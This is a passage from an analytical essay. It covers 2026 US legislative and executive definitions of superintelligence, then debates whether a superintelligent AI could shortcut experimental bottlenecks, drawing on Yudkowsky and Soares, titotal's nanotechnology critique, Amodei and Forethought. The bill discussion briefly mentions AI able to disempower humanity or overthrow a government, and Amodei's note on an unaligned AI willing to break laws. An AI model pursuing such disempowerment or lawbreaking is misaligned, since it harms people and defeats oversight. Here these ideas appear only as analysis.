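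Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to write such a law. Their one-page summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so this wording would have banned AGI too. If Brockman was right about Astra, OpenAI released a model that met the definition on the day Sanders announced the bill.

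The sponsors had changed the description by 23 September, when they introduced the bill. In their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence is an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This is still a much lower bar than the petition's. As in Bostrom's 2014 definition, "human" could mean a typical person. The AI need not exceed human performance by any particular margin, and "most" could mean little more than half.

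Under both descriptions, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Because this part of the definition depends on a system's possible effect on the world, a system with narrow abilities might qualify if those abilities were dangerous enough. To apply it to an unreleased system, an official would have to judge how far clever planning could overcome armies, shortages of equipment and people's refusal to cooperate. RobertM and Amodei disagree about a similar question.

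The sponsors also wanted the ban to take effect before anyone reached superintelligence, so they included its precursors. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

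Reason objects that the bill would therefore outlaw AI that leading companies have already built, since the sponsors' press release says that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating the work.

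The objection is correct if automating part of the research is enough to break the law. But the sponsors may have intended this. Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The bill would in any case pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The more serious problem is that it is unclear whether "automate" refers to some of the work or all of it. Researchers need to know this beforehand, because the bill allows up to 20 years in prison and covers reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

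In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) objects more broadly that no technical, scientific or legal definition exists for deciding when a model has become superintelligent. He would rather apply existing laws against fraud, hacking and other harmful conduct. There is no agreed test, but legislators often replace a vague standard, such as being too drunk to drive, with a measurable one, such as a blood alcohol limit. An equivalent for AI would have to measure something that reliably comes before the danger, and nobody has yet shown what that is.

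The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Casar now hopes the new Congress will pass a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI. Such a bill could avoid defining superintelligence, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the present bill mentions once without defining.

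### The executive order of September 2026

President Donald Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. A week later he signed an executive order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. It requires federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change older documents.

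The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that a federal statute already gives to "artificial intelligence", so the new name covers the same systems as the old one. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it includes a program that recommends films. Trump's stated reason for the change concerns only the most advanced systems, which in the order's words "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

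A new definition might remove this mismatch. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation that defines Super Intelligence by the capabilities of those advanced systems. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal seems to have been publicly reported by the beginning of December. Kratsios may still have met it, because the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

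Only Congress can change the statute. If it adopted a definition limited to the most advanced models, laws that rely on the current definition of AI might no longer cover simpler products, such as software that ranks job applicants. A broader definition could extend those laws to products they don't cover now.

### For and against the new name

The best argument for the change is that names are conventions, and "artificial intelligence" isn't an especially good one. The term is seventy years old, and "artificial" can suggest an imitation of thinking even when a system produces useful original work. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), said the name should reflect "the full promise and opportunities of this technology". The order also does little legal harm for now, because it leaves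 every statute unchanged and anyone who knows the rule can translate one term into the other.

The main argument against the change is that "superintelligence" already meant something else. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the change an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". It immediately caused confusion. Trump told the UN, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar answered that experts were warning it could kill countless people. If Trump meant AI in general, he and Casar were talking about different things. Mondaq also raises the practical concern that federal language may drift away from the terms in state laws and international standards.

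The case against is stronger, because another new name could have improved AI's image without causing this confusion. Trump's poll on the social network X before the order also offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to Amar Ujala's Hindi-language report *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’*. Neither was already the standard name for something else.

### Who adopted it

Federal agencies adopted the new term in their documents before their staff got used to saying it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a notice that it was switching to the term. About a month after the order, Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using "SI-powered" to describe surveillance technology in its tenders, Amar Ujala reported, but researchers from the Pentagon to the national laboratories still said "AI" in meetings and then hesitantly corrected themselves. Pete Hegseth,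 who runs the Pentagon, had also used the old term by mistake.

On the day of the order, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controls and audits for advanced models. The accord's title includes "Super Intelligence", which RobertM thinks Amodei probably doesn't believe in. Amodei's signature is no evidence either way, because the White House was using the word for all AI. Zuckerberg and Musk have adopted the new term in their own remarks. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Musk said "AI" at one White House event and corrected himself to "SI", and it is unclear how far other technology leaders will follow.

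The order doesn't bind private companies, the press or independent regulators, as Maalaimalar's Tamil-language report *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* points out. Trump has tried other ways to persuade them. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", and later that month he complained that the Wall Street Journal was still using it. In late November he criticised a Fox News host for doing the same and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* concluded that the term had "failed to find acceptance", which seems fair for the press but too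 strong for federal agencies.

### One model under three definitions

GPT-6 Astra shows how much these uses differ. It counts as Super Intelligence under the statutory definition because it is a machine-based system that makes predictions and recommendations for objectives people give it, and the much weaker chatbots that came before it count for the same reason.

Under the petition's definition, Astra isn't superintelligent. The petition requires a significant lead over every human on essentially all cognitive tasks, and even Brockman, whose company makes Astra, claimed only that it might count as AGI. Current models still have the weaknesses in continual learning and robust planning that Genewein and colleagues describe, and many cognitive tasks require one or both of these abilities.

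Astra fails Tegmark's test as well. If any person outperforms Astra at a task, humanity together must also outperform it, because that person is part of humanity. A later model could pass the petition's test and still fail Tegmark's if it outperformed every individual scientist but not the scientific community as a whole.

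## The case that a large enough gap gets round the bottlenecks

People who expect very fast results from superintelligence don't claim it could skip every delay. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

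They then argue that the comparison is too pessimistic, because a good enough thinker can also shorten the hour in the shop. In science, that hour is the wait for experimental results, and they think better reasoning can replace much of it. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, concludes that a superintelligence could quickly develop many technologies that "would likely take humanity decades, centuries, or millennia to figure out". RobertM makes a similar argument but says less about how this would happen. He told a reader that he had no new arguments for it and mentioned some familiar ones: people vary widely in ability, human brains are constrained and poorly optimised, and scientific institutions still haven't worked out important details of how very common illnesses spread.

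### What the claim requires

Written out step by step, the bypass claim needs five premises:

1. A mind can be far more capable than any human mind, because it thinks much faster, thinks better, or both.
2. Much of the time that progress takes is due to people's methods, so quicker routes to the same results exist.
3. A mind that is far enough ahead would find those routes.
4. It could also use them. It would have the equipment, materials and permission, and setting up the new route would take less time than the old route.
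5. In nearly every field, no slow step would remain without a quick alternative.

Most of the published argument is about whether such minds are possible and whether they would find quicker routes. Much less of it is about how long those routes would take to put into use.

### Chimpanzees and people

A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is about three times as large. Yet people have walked on the Moon, and the survival of wild chimpanzees depends largely on what people do to their forests. If this modest biological difference had such large effects, a further step of similar size might too.

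There is also reason to doubt that people are near the top of the range of possible intelligence. Human ancestors became more intelligent over millions of years, and civilisation then appeared before brains had time to change much more. People may therefore be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a civilisation.

*Limits to Learning* objects that the usual comparison treats intelligence as a property of an individual brain. A person who grew up alone in a forest would invent very little, and people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without farming. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer comes from knowledge that earlier generations gained by trial and error and passed on.

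This objection weakens the chimpanzee argument as evidence for *fast* results, because humanity's extra intelligence took a very long time to have much effect. It is weaker against the idea that a gap can have large effects, since chimpanzees never built up a comparable body of knowledge. And an AI would start with humanity's written record and could copy whatever it learned to other machines.

Another objection is that the step from chimpanzee to human crossed a threshold that can only be crossed once, so any better mind would only be faster. But the claim that a large intelligence gap could get past the bottlenecks is about how soon problems are solved, so a problem that would take people five centuries still counts as a serious bottleneck for everybody alive today.

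The comparison with chimpanzees still rests on a single past step, so it can't show how much the next one would add or that a machine could easily get far ahead. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the returns from using intelligence to create more intelligence as a set of open questions.

### Brain hardware and the speed of thought

The physical differences between brains and computers are easier to measure. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom's book says digital components run ten million times as fast as neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. A computer can also have far more parts than would fit in a skull, and people can edit and copy its software. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* suggests that the laws of physics may prevent the human brain from evolving to become much more powerful. If so, that limit needn't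 apply to computers.

Evolution has also had little time to refine whatever is distinctive about human brains. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a mutation that improves reproduction by 3%, a large advantage for a mutation. In a population of 100,000, it takes an average of 768 generations to spread to everyone, or about 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. Most such mutations die out before they spread.

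However, the slowness of neurons may be a sensible way to save energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a datacentre can use millions of times as much. A machine can therefore be faster than the brain without being better designed, if it has enough power.

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate on If Anyone Builds It that existing hardware could run human-style thought 10,000 times faster than a brain. They start from a transistor that switches a billion times a second and a neuron that fires 100 times a second, and then allow 1,000 switches, one after another, for each time the neuron fires:

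$$\frac{10^9 \text{ switches per second}}{10^2 \text{ firings per second} \times 10^3 \text{ switches per firing}} = 10^4$$

The figure of 1,000 counts only the transistor steps that must happen in order, so imitating a neuron could take many more than 1,000 transistors working side by side. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation determines whether a neuron fires. Their estimate also leaves out the time needed to move data between chips and the cost of running so many transistors. It is therefore an argument about what the hardware permits, and a system that anyone could afford to run might think much more slowly.

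At 10,000 times human speed, a mind does about a week of thinking in a minute, nearly 14 months in an hour and 27 years in a day. This makes little direct difference to the invented medicine with its eight years of trials. Going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed cuts the thinking from about a week to less than two hours, so the medicine arrives only about a week sooner.

The extra speed also gives the faster mind time to look for a way round the bottleneck. During an eight-year trial, it has 80,000 years of thinking time to come up with a quicker alternative. Whether it succeeds depends on whether one exists and whether the mind can find it without the trial's results.

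### Limits of method and limits of nature

In the seventeenth century, every design for a flying machine failed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on If Anyone Builds It that this showed only that a working design was hard to find, since flight was clearly possible for birds. An engineer needs only one design that works, however many fail. They also quote the writer Arthur C. Clarke's claim that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

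The Human Genome Project is their main example of people speeding up their own research. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. Much of the original schedule therefore reflected the methods of the time. But the project had run for 11 years before those final two. A superintelligence that started with the old equipment would also have to develop and build something better, though it might take far less time.

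Famous examples of broken limits are a biased sample because people tell fewer stories about the limits that held, such as the one on perpetual motion machines. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by restricting their argument to concrete feats that the laws of physics allow. They also concede that sceptics have often been right that a technology was further off than the greatest optimists believed. This matters because the bypass claim is about when something will happen, while Clarke's remark is about whether it ever will.

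### Ways round an experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares give several ways in which better thinking could reduce the need for slow experiments. The simplest is to get more out of existing data. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests scientists could have done this with Einstein's theory of gravity. Another way is to find a quicker test that answers the same question. To test a treatment meant to keep mice alive for three years, for example, researchers might look for a change in the blood after one month that predicts how long a mouse will live.

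Someone first has to show that the change predicts lifespan. A clever analysis might do this within days if laboratories have kept suitable blood samples from past mouse studies. Otherwise, researchers may need one full-length study before they can trust the quick test.

A system could also run many quick but unreliable tests at once. If each test is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 tests will be right about 98% of the time. Repetition helps much less if the errors have a shared cause. For example, if a drug affects mice and people differently, a hundred tests on mouse cells will all be misleading about its effect on people.

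Complicated tests can provide more information for the same effort. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Number the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and write each number in binary, using ten digits. Prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit, and add a compound to a mixture whenever its number has a 1 in that position. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the effective compound's number are 1, and so identify it. Ten tests can replace a thousand, as long as the compounds don't interfere with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to take this approach much further, using results too complicated for people to interpret.

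They also suggest building better instruments. An AI might order one bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of asking a laboratory to make each drug separately. Or it could skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. This works better for machines than for medicines, because a doctor can't safely give a patient ten drugs in the hope that one is correct.

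People already adjust their methods in this way. Software engineers test constantly because a failed test does little harm. Space probe designers work hard to get everything right before launch, and they include general-purpose equipment that they can control from Earth to run experiments they think of later. This is persuasive evidence that thinking can replace some testing. But a probe still takes years to reach the outer planets, however well its designers prepare.

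Pooling tests and running them in parallel save equipment, and they save time when researchers would otherwise test one thing after another. But they don't shorten the last remaining test. To get that test's answer sooner, the AI needs a faster proxy, existing data that already contains the answer, or an accurate simulation.

Simulation is itself limited by computing power. *For FAI* points out that the Schrödinger equation, which describes how atoms and molecules behave, becomes much harder to solve as the number of particles grows. An exact description of 50 particles, each with two possible states, generally needs about a million billion numbers, and each further particle doubles the total. *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist writing as titotal, adds that high-quality chemical simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers.

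Engineers rarely need exact answers, and a superintelligence might find much better approximations. It would still need enough measurements to know when an approximation was reliable, so simulation can replace many experiments but not all.

### The nanotechnology dispute

Molecular nanotechnology is the most disputed example of what a superintelligence might achieve quickly. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the engineer Eric Drexler's version, in which programmable "nanofactories", desktop-sized or larger, would guide molecules into chosen positions to build whatever a data file specifies. A factory that could also copy itself would greatly reduce the wait for equipment. One gram of machinery that doubled every day would become about 1,000 tonnes in 30 days if the energy and materials lasted.

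Supporters offer living cells as proof that fast self-copying machinery is possible. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes trees as high technology because they use sunlight to power molecular machines, which turn carbon dioxide and water into wood, leaves and more molecular machines. Yudkowsky and Soares point to algae, which are microscopic, run on sunlight and can double their population in less than a day. The ribosomes inside them follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins, which can help make other materials, such as bone.

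If Anyone Builds It treats cells as the minimum that technology could achieve. A design that needs several changes at once is hard for evolution to produce if each change is useless without the others. Evolution also relies mainly on proteins, which fold under forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond. An engineer could make all the changes together and choose a stronger material. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that an artificial red blood cell with a diamond or corundum shell could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design may not work.

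Cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves quickly, but not that a factory can build almost anything, because algae only make more algae. In a passage in *Grey goo is unlikely*, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that controlling atoms during a reaction requires "something very much like an enzyme". A nanofactory that needed enzymes might share many of the limitations of living cells. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* argues that visions of self-copying machines devouring the Earth are probably wrong, but that radical nanotechnology could still bring great benefits.

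titotal examined what happened when researchers tried to develop such a factory. In the early 2000s, a group that included Freitas planned to build structures out of diamond and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. One basic step was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a tiny tool. The tool has to bond to the atoms to carry them, so it may pull them away again when it withdraws. In one early simulation, a tool containing germanium failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. The tools could also stick to each other. A later simulation reported that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found surprising.

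The laboratory work didn't get as far as testing the tool. The physicist Philip Moriarty and his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface, so they switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. In 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, whose author has a relevant PhD, gives a "wild guess" of a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives within a couple of decades without transformative AI.

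People usually reply that the pace of human research doesn't show what a superintelligence would do. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic said that titotal's evidence had little to do with the real disagreement. titotal answered that they had investigated one proposed technology and had never claimed to refute concerns about AI as a whole. The difficulties with diamond are relevant to that technology, but they don't rule out every other material.

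Kokotajlo developed this reply in the comments on titotal's post. He asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, and guessed the chance of something very powerful along those lines at about 50%. He put the chance that it would use diamond-like material at only about 5%. titotal was also more than 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria was possible, although not necessarily one as powerful as Drexler imagined. Yudkowsky commented that he had mostly stopped using "diamondoid" and now preferred "covalently bonded", which covers many more materials. A claim about this broader class of materials is more likely to be true but harder to test.

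By this point, titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about development time. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because human laboratory staff would work at human speed and an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought the laboratory might take a year or two if a whole country cooperated with the AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares offer only a "best guess" that testing needn't take very long, and they say their book's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

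Elsewhere, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a much faster route, in which a fast intelligence goes from predicting how proteins fold to building simple molecular machinery in about a week, including the time for courier deliveries. If it thought a million times faster than a human, it would have nearly 20,000 years of thinking time in that week. AI programs have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but no such machinery has followed. This shows that predicting structures was only one part of the problem, but it doesn't refute the scenario, because those programs aren't fast general intelligences.

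Cells are strong evidence of what molecular machines can do once they exist. But the bypass claim is about how long an engineer would need to invent different ones, and cells provide almost no evidence about that.

### Why people can't list all the options

Even if a person can think of only a few ways to shorten an experiment, a much more intelligent system might find others. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains why, using the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a much weaker player can't predict all of them.

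The problem is worse outside chess, where people may not know the relevant rules. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses "cognitive uncontainability" for cases where people can't effectively imagine or search through an AI's options. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on LessWrong, describes an even larger gap, where people wouldn't recognise the solution if they saw it in advance. Someone in the tenth century who saw the plans for an air conditioner couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because they didn't know the physics behind it.

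This doesn't apply to every problem. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* excludes very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best possible play. A system can also be unpredictable without being more capable than people, for example because it looks for solutions where people don't.

A more serious difficulty is that a limit may be close even if we don't know where it is. The novelist Hugh Howey gives chess as an example in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* He points out that computers quickly overtook the best human players, but the strongest programs then improved more slowly near a rating of a little over 3,500, compared with about 3,000 for top humans. Chess is a closed game, so it is weak evidence about the limits in medicine or engineering, but it shows that a machine can pass people quickly and then reach a ceiling.

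A ceiling can still leave room for a decisive advantage. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95% of the available points, although human and computer ratings are only roughly comparable. People can expect a computer with that lead to win even though they can't predict its moves.

That confidence comes from thousands of games, and we have no comparable record of superintelligences shortening biological experiments. Chess players also know that winning is possible. There may be no way to learn in one month whether a treatment keeps mice alive for three years. Someone in the tenth century who trusted later generations to find ways to cool houses and give people eternal youth would, so far, have been right only about cooling houses.

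The argument from unpredictability is therefore a good reason not to call a bottleneck permanent just because nobody can think of a way round it, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular bottleneck will be overcome.

### Some bottlenecks or all of them

A modest version of the bypass claim is that a superintelligence gets round some bottlenecks in some fields. The full version is that work that would take people years takes days in every field. The premises have to establish different things for each version.

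| Premise | Modest version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Minds far above the human level are possible | A moderate lead may be enough | Needs a very large lead |
| Quicker routes exist | For some slow steps | For every slow step that matters |
| The AI would find them | In some cases | Reliably, and within days |
| The AI could use them | Where it has the means and permission | Almost everywhere, with very little time for setting up |
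| No slow step remains without a quick alternative | Not needed | Needed in nearly every field |

Even one unavoidable step can greatly limit how much a project speeds up. Suppose a ten-year project includes a six-month test that can't be shortened or replaced, and a superintelligence cuts the time for everything else by 99%. The project then takes about seven months, which is 17 times faster but still far longer than ten days.

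The modest version of this case is well supported. The genome project shows that better methods can speed up research, pooled tests get more information from fewer experiments, and space-probe designers already think harder when testing is expensive. A mind far better than theirs could very likely find further improvements.

The full version has much weaker support. Chimpanzees, computer hardware and living cells are evidence about what is possible, but none shows that every important delay in nearly every field has a quick alternative. Defenders of the bypass claim don't always go that far. RobertM's example was strong nanotechnology in less than a couple of decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very intelligent minds would sometimes have to wait for results. Yudkowsky's one-week scenario comes closest to turning years into days, but it covers a single technology and assumes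 that the laboratories and couriers do what the AI needs.

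## The case that progress speeds up but the outside world limits it

Yudkowsky's one-week route to molecular machinery works only if laboratories and couriers keep up with the AI. Amodei thinks the outside world usually wouldn't keep up, at least at first. He expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of medical progress within five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could produce a century of progress in one year.

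Amodei's argument depends on a fairly specific kind of AI, which he calls powerful AI because he finds "AGI" imprecise and associates it with science fiction and hype. Besides being smarter than Nobel laureates and running in millions of fast copies, it can do anything a person working remotely can do, such as using a keyboard, ordering materials or giving people instructions. It can work on a task by itself for weeks, and its copies can work separately or as a team. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and it could design new ones. A system that only answered questions would have to wait for people at every step, but powerful AI could run the laboratory itself, so the remaining delays would come mainly from experiments, equipment and institutions.

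### Between an instant singularity and negligible gains

Amodei rejects the forecast that superior intelligence would build on itself and solve almost every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days. He says even a country of geniuses would have to build hardware and wait for biological experiments. He also rejects the forecast that better thinking would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit progress. He notes that careful thinkers such as Tyler Cowen and Matthew Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts they fully believe it. He disagrees because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

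Few people hold either extreme view, so rejecting both doesn't settle much. Amodei's more useful proposal is to study the *marginal returns to intelligence*, or how much and how soon being smarter helps with each task. It could help a lot with proving a theorem but hardly at all with waiting out a chemical reaction. He knows of no economics that deals with this directly. The closest work he can name is about general-purpose technologies and the investments that must accompany them.

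### The five limits

Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

- *Speed of the outside world:* Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones. A project such as curing a cancer may therefore have a minimum length, however intelligent the researchers are.
- *Need for data:* Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. More intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
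- *Intrinsic complexity:* In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. Even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- *Constraints from humans:* The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. Nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators work well, but regulation or misplaced fear has reduced their impact.
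- *Physical laws:* Nothing travels faster than light, stirred pudding doesn't unstir, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Some of these limits are much firmer than others. Physical laws are permanent, but an AI can collect missing data. The human constraints hold only for an AI that respects them. Amodei says that an aligned AI, one that shares people's goals, wouldn't want to break laws or harm anyone, and he treats an AI that would do so as a separate question about risk.

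Supporters of the bypass claim dispute the limit set by the speed of the outside world more than any other limit. They agree that greater intelligence would not make a cell divide faster, but they think a sufficiently intelligent observer would need to watch far fewer cells.

### Limits that loosen with time

Amodei partly agrees with them. He thinks the other factors would heavily limit what intelligence can do at first, but that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" them, although they might never disappear. For example, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help build the bigger accelerator. It might also help improve the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

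This is the modest version of the bypass claim, so Amodei and RobertM disagree mostly about how long it would take to get round the bottlenecks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a research programme takes six years with live animals and one year with cells in a dish, but that a reliable cell test takes four years to develop. The first programme to wait for the test takes five years, so it saves only one. Every later programme saves five. A forecast for the first few years after powerful AI arrives can therefore be cautious even if the forecast for the following decades is extreme.

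### A century of biology in five to ten years

Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field, because they think it can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that powerful AI would also work as a virtual biologist, designing experiments, running them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing new ways of measuring.

Amodei's estimate begins with a small number of discoveries that he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for observing living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, better microscopes and cheap genome sequencing. Biologists make perhaps one such discovery a year, and Amodei believes the rate could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented researchers. He points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests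 skill more than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Successful projects have often been cheap or afterthoughts, so lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.

Ten such discoveries a year would add up to 50 in five years and 100 in ten, as many as human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He thinks it could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

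The calculation assumes that the rest of biology keeps up with the major discoveries, and Amodei says it mostly follows from them. If those discoveries drove half of progress and the other half continued at today's pace, biology as a whole would speed up 5.5 times. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, which is still at the bottom of his range.

His evidence for the tenfold increase is weaker. A scientist who makes one great discovery tends to get more money, equipment and students, which make a second discovery more likely regardless of talent. His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. Biologists had known of it in bacteria since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. But they didn't establish until the 2000s that bacteria use it to defend themselves against viruses, so part of the delay was spent waiting for evidence. Better scientists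 could probably have shortened that wait, but perhaps not tenfold.

### Why ten years is easier than one

Amodei thinks progress could speed up more than tenfold. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold pace. He treats the two cases differently because he expects an unavoidable delay on each project but thinks a great many projects could run at once.

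Suppose that each major discovery takes three rounds of experiments, and that each round lasts eight months and depends on the one before. If *n* is the number of rounds and *L* is the length of each, the shortest possible time is

$$n \times L = 3 \times 8 \text{ months} = 2 \text{ years}.$$

An AI that starts 1,000 of these projects at the same time will have no discoveries after one year, but could have as many as 1,000 after two. In ten years it can complete five sets of projects, each building on the last.

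Clinical trials would slow progress a lot if every medicine needed eight years of them. Amodei thinks trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. Other things being equal, a drug with twice the effect can be tested on about a quarter as many patients. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is large. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have taken about two. For a drug that works really well, he allows roughly one year from start to finish, with a few attempts to get it right. This is close to the view of the more hopeful forecaster in the invented medicine example, who expected eight years of trials to shrink to one.

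The COVID vaccines are a favourable case for fast testing, because infections were so common that researchers could see within months whether the vaccines worked. A treatment for ageing takes much longer to test. Amodei recognises this and suggests that the most important need might be reliable biomarkers, measurements of the body that show how fast someone is ageing. He adds that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade before knowing that they had done so. Getting treatments to people would also take time. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

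### Forethought's argument from research effort

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a century of progress in a decade, but for technology in general. It starts from how fast the total amount of thinking devoted to research could grow, whereas Amodei starts from which kinds of discovery matter in biology and what holds them back.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper estimates that the cost of running an AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run AIs grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. While AI does little research, this growth hardly affects the total. It matters much more once AIs contribute as much as people do. If each group contributes one unit at that point and the trends continue, total effort a year later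 is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1.04 + 25}{1 + 1} \approx 13.$$

Human research effort, growing at 4% a year, would take about 65 years to increase that much. According to the paper, 25-fold annual growth is probably too low an estimate, because developers could use some of the improvement to make each AI researcher smarter instead of running more of them.

This argument doesn't depend on Amodei's judgement about who discovered CRISPR or how soon they could have done it. Its weakness is that more effort doesn't always produce proportionally more progress. Thirteen times as many physicists can't do thirteen times as much if they are all waiting for data from the same accelerator. The paper accepts that progress will be uneven, with the largest gains in areas such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation, and smaller gains where experiments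 are slow or expensive.

One of its examples of a slower field is drug development, which is central to Amodei's forecast. Forethought's century of progress covers all technology and could consist largely of advances in computing, while Amodei's has to come from biology and medicine. The two estimates therefore support each other less than their similar figures suggest.

### What Amodei has said since 2024

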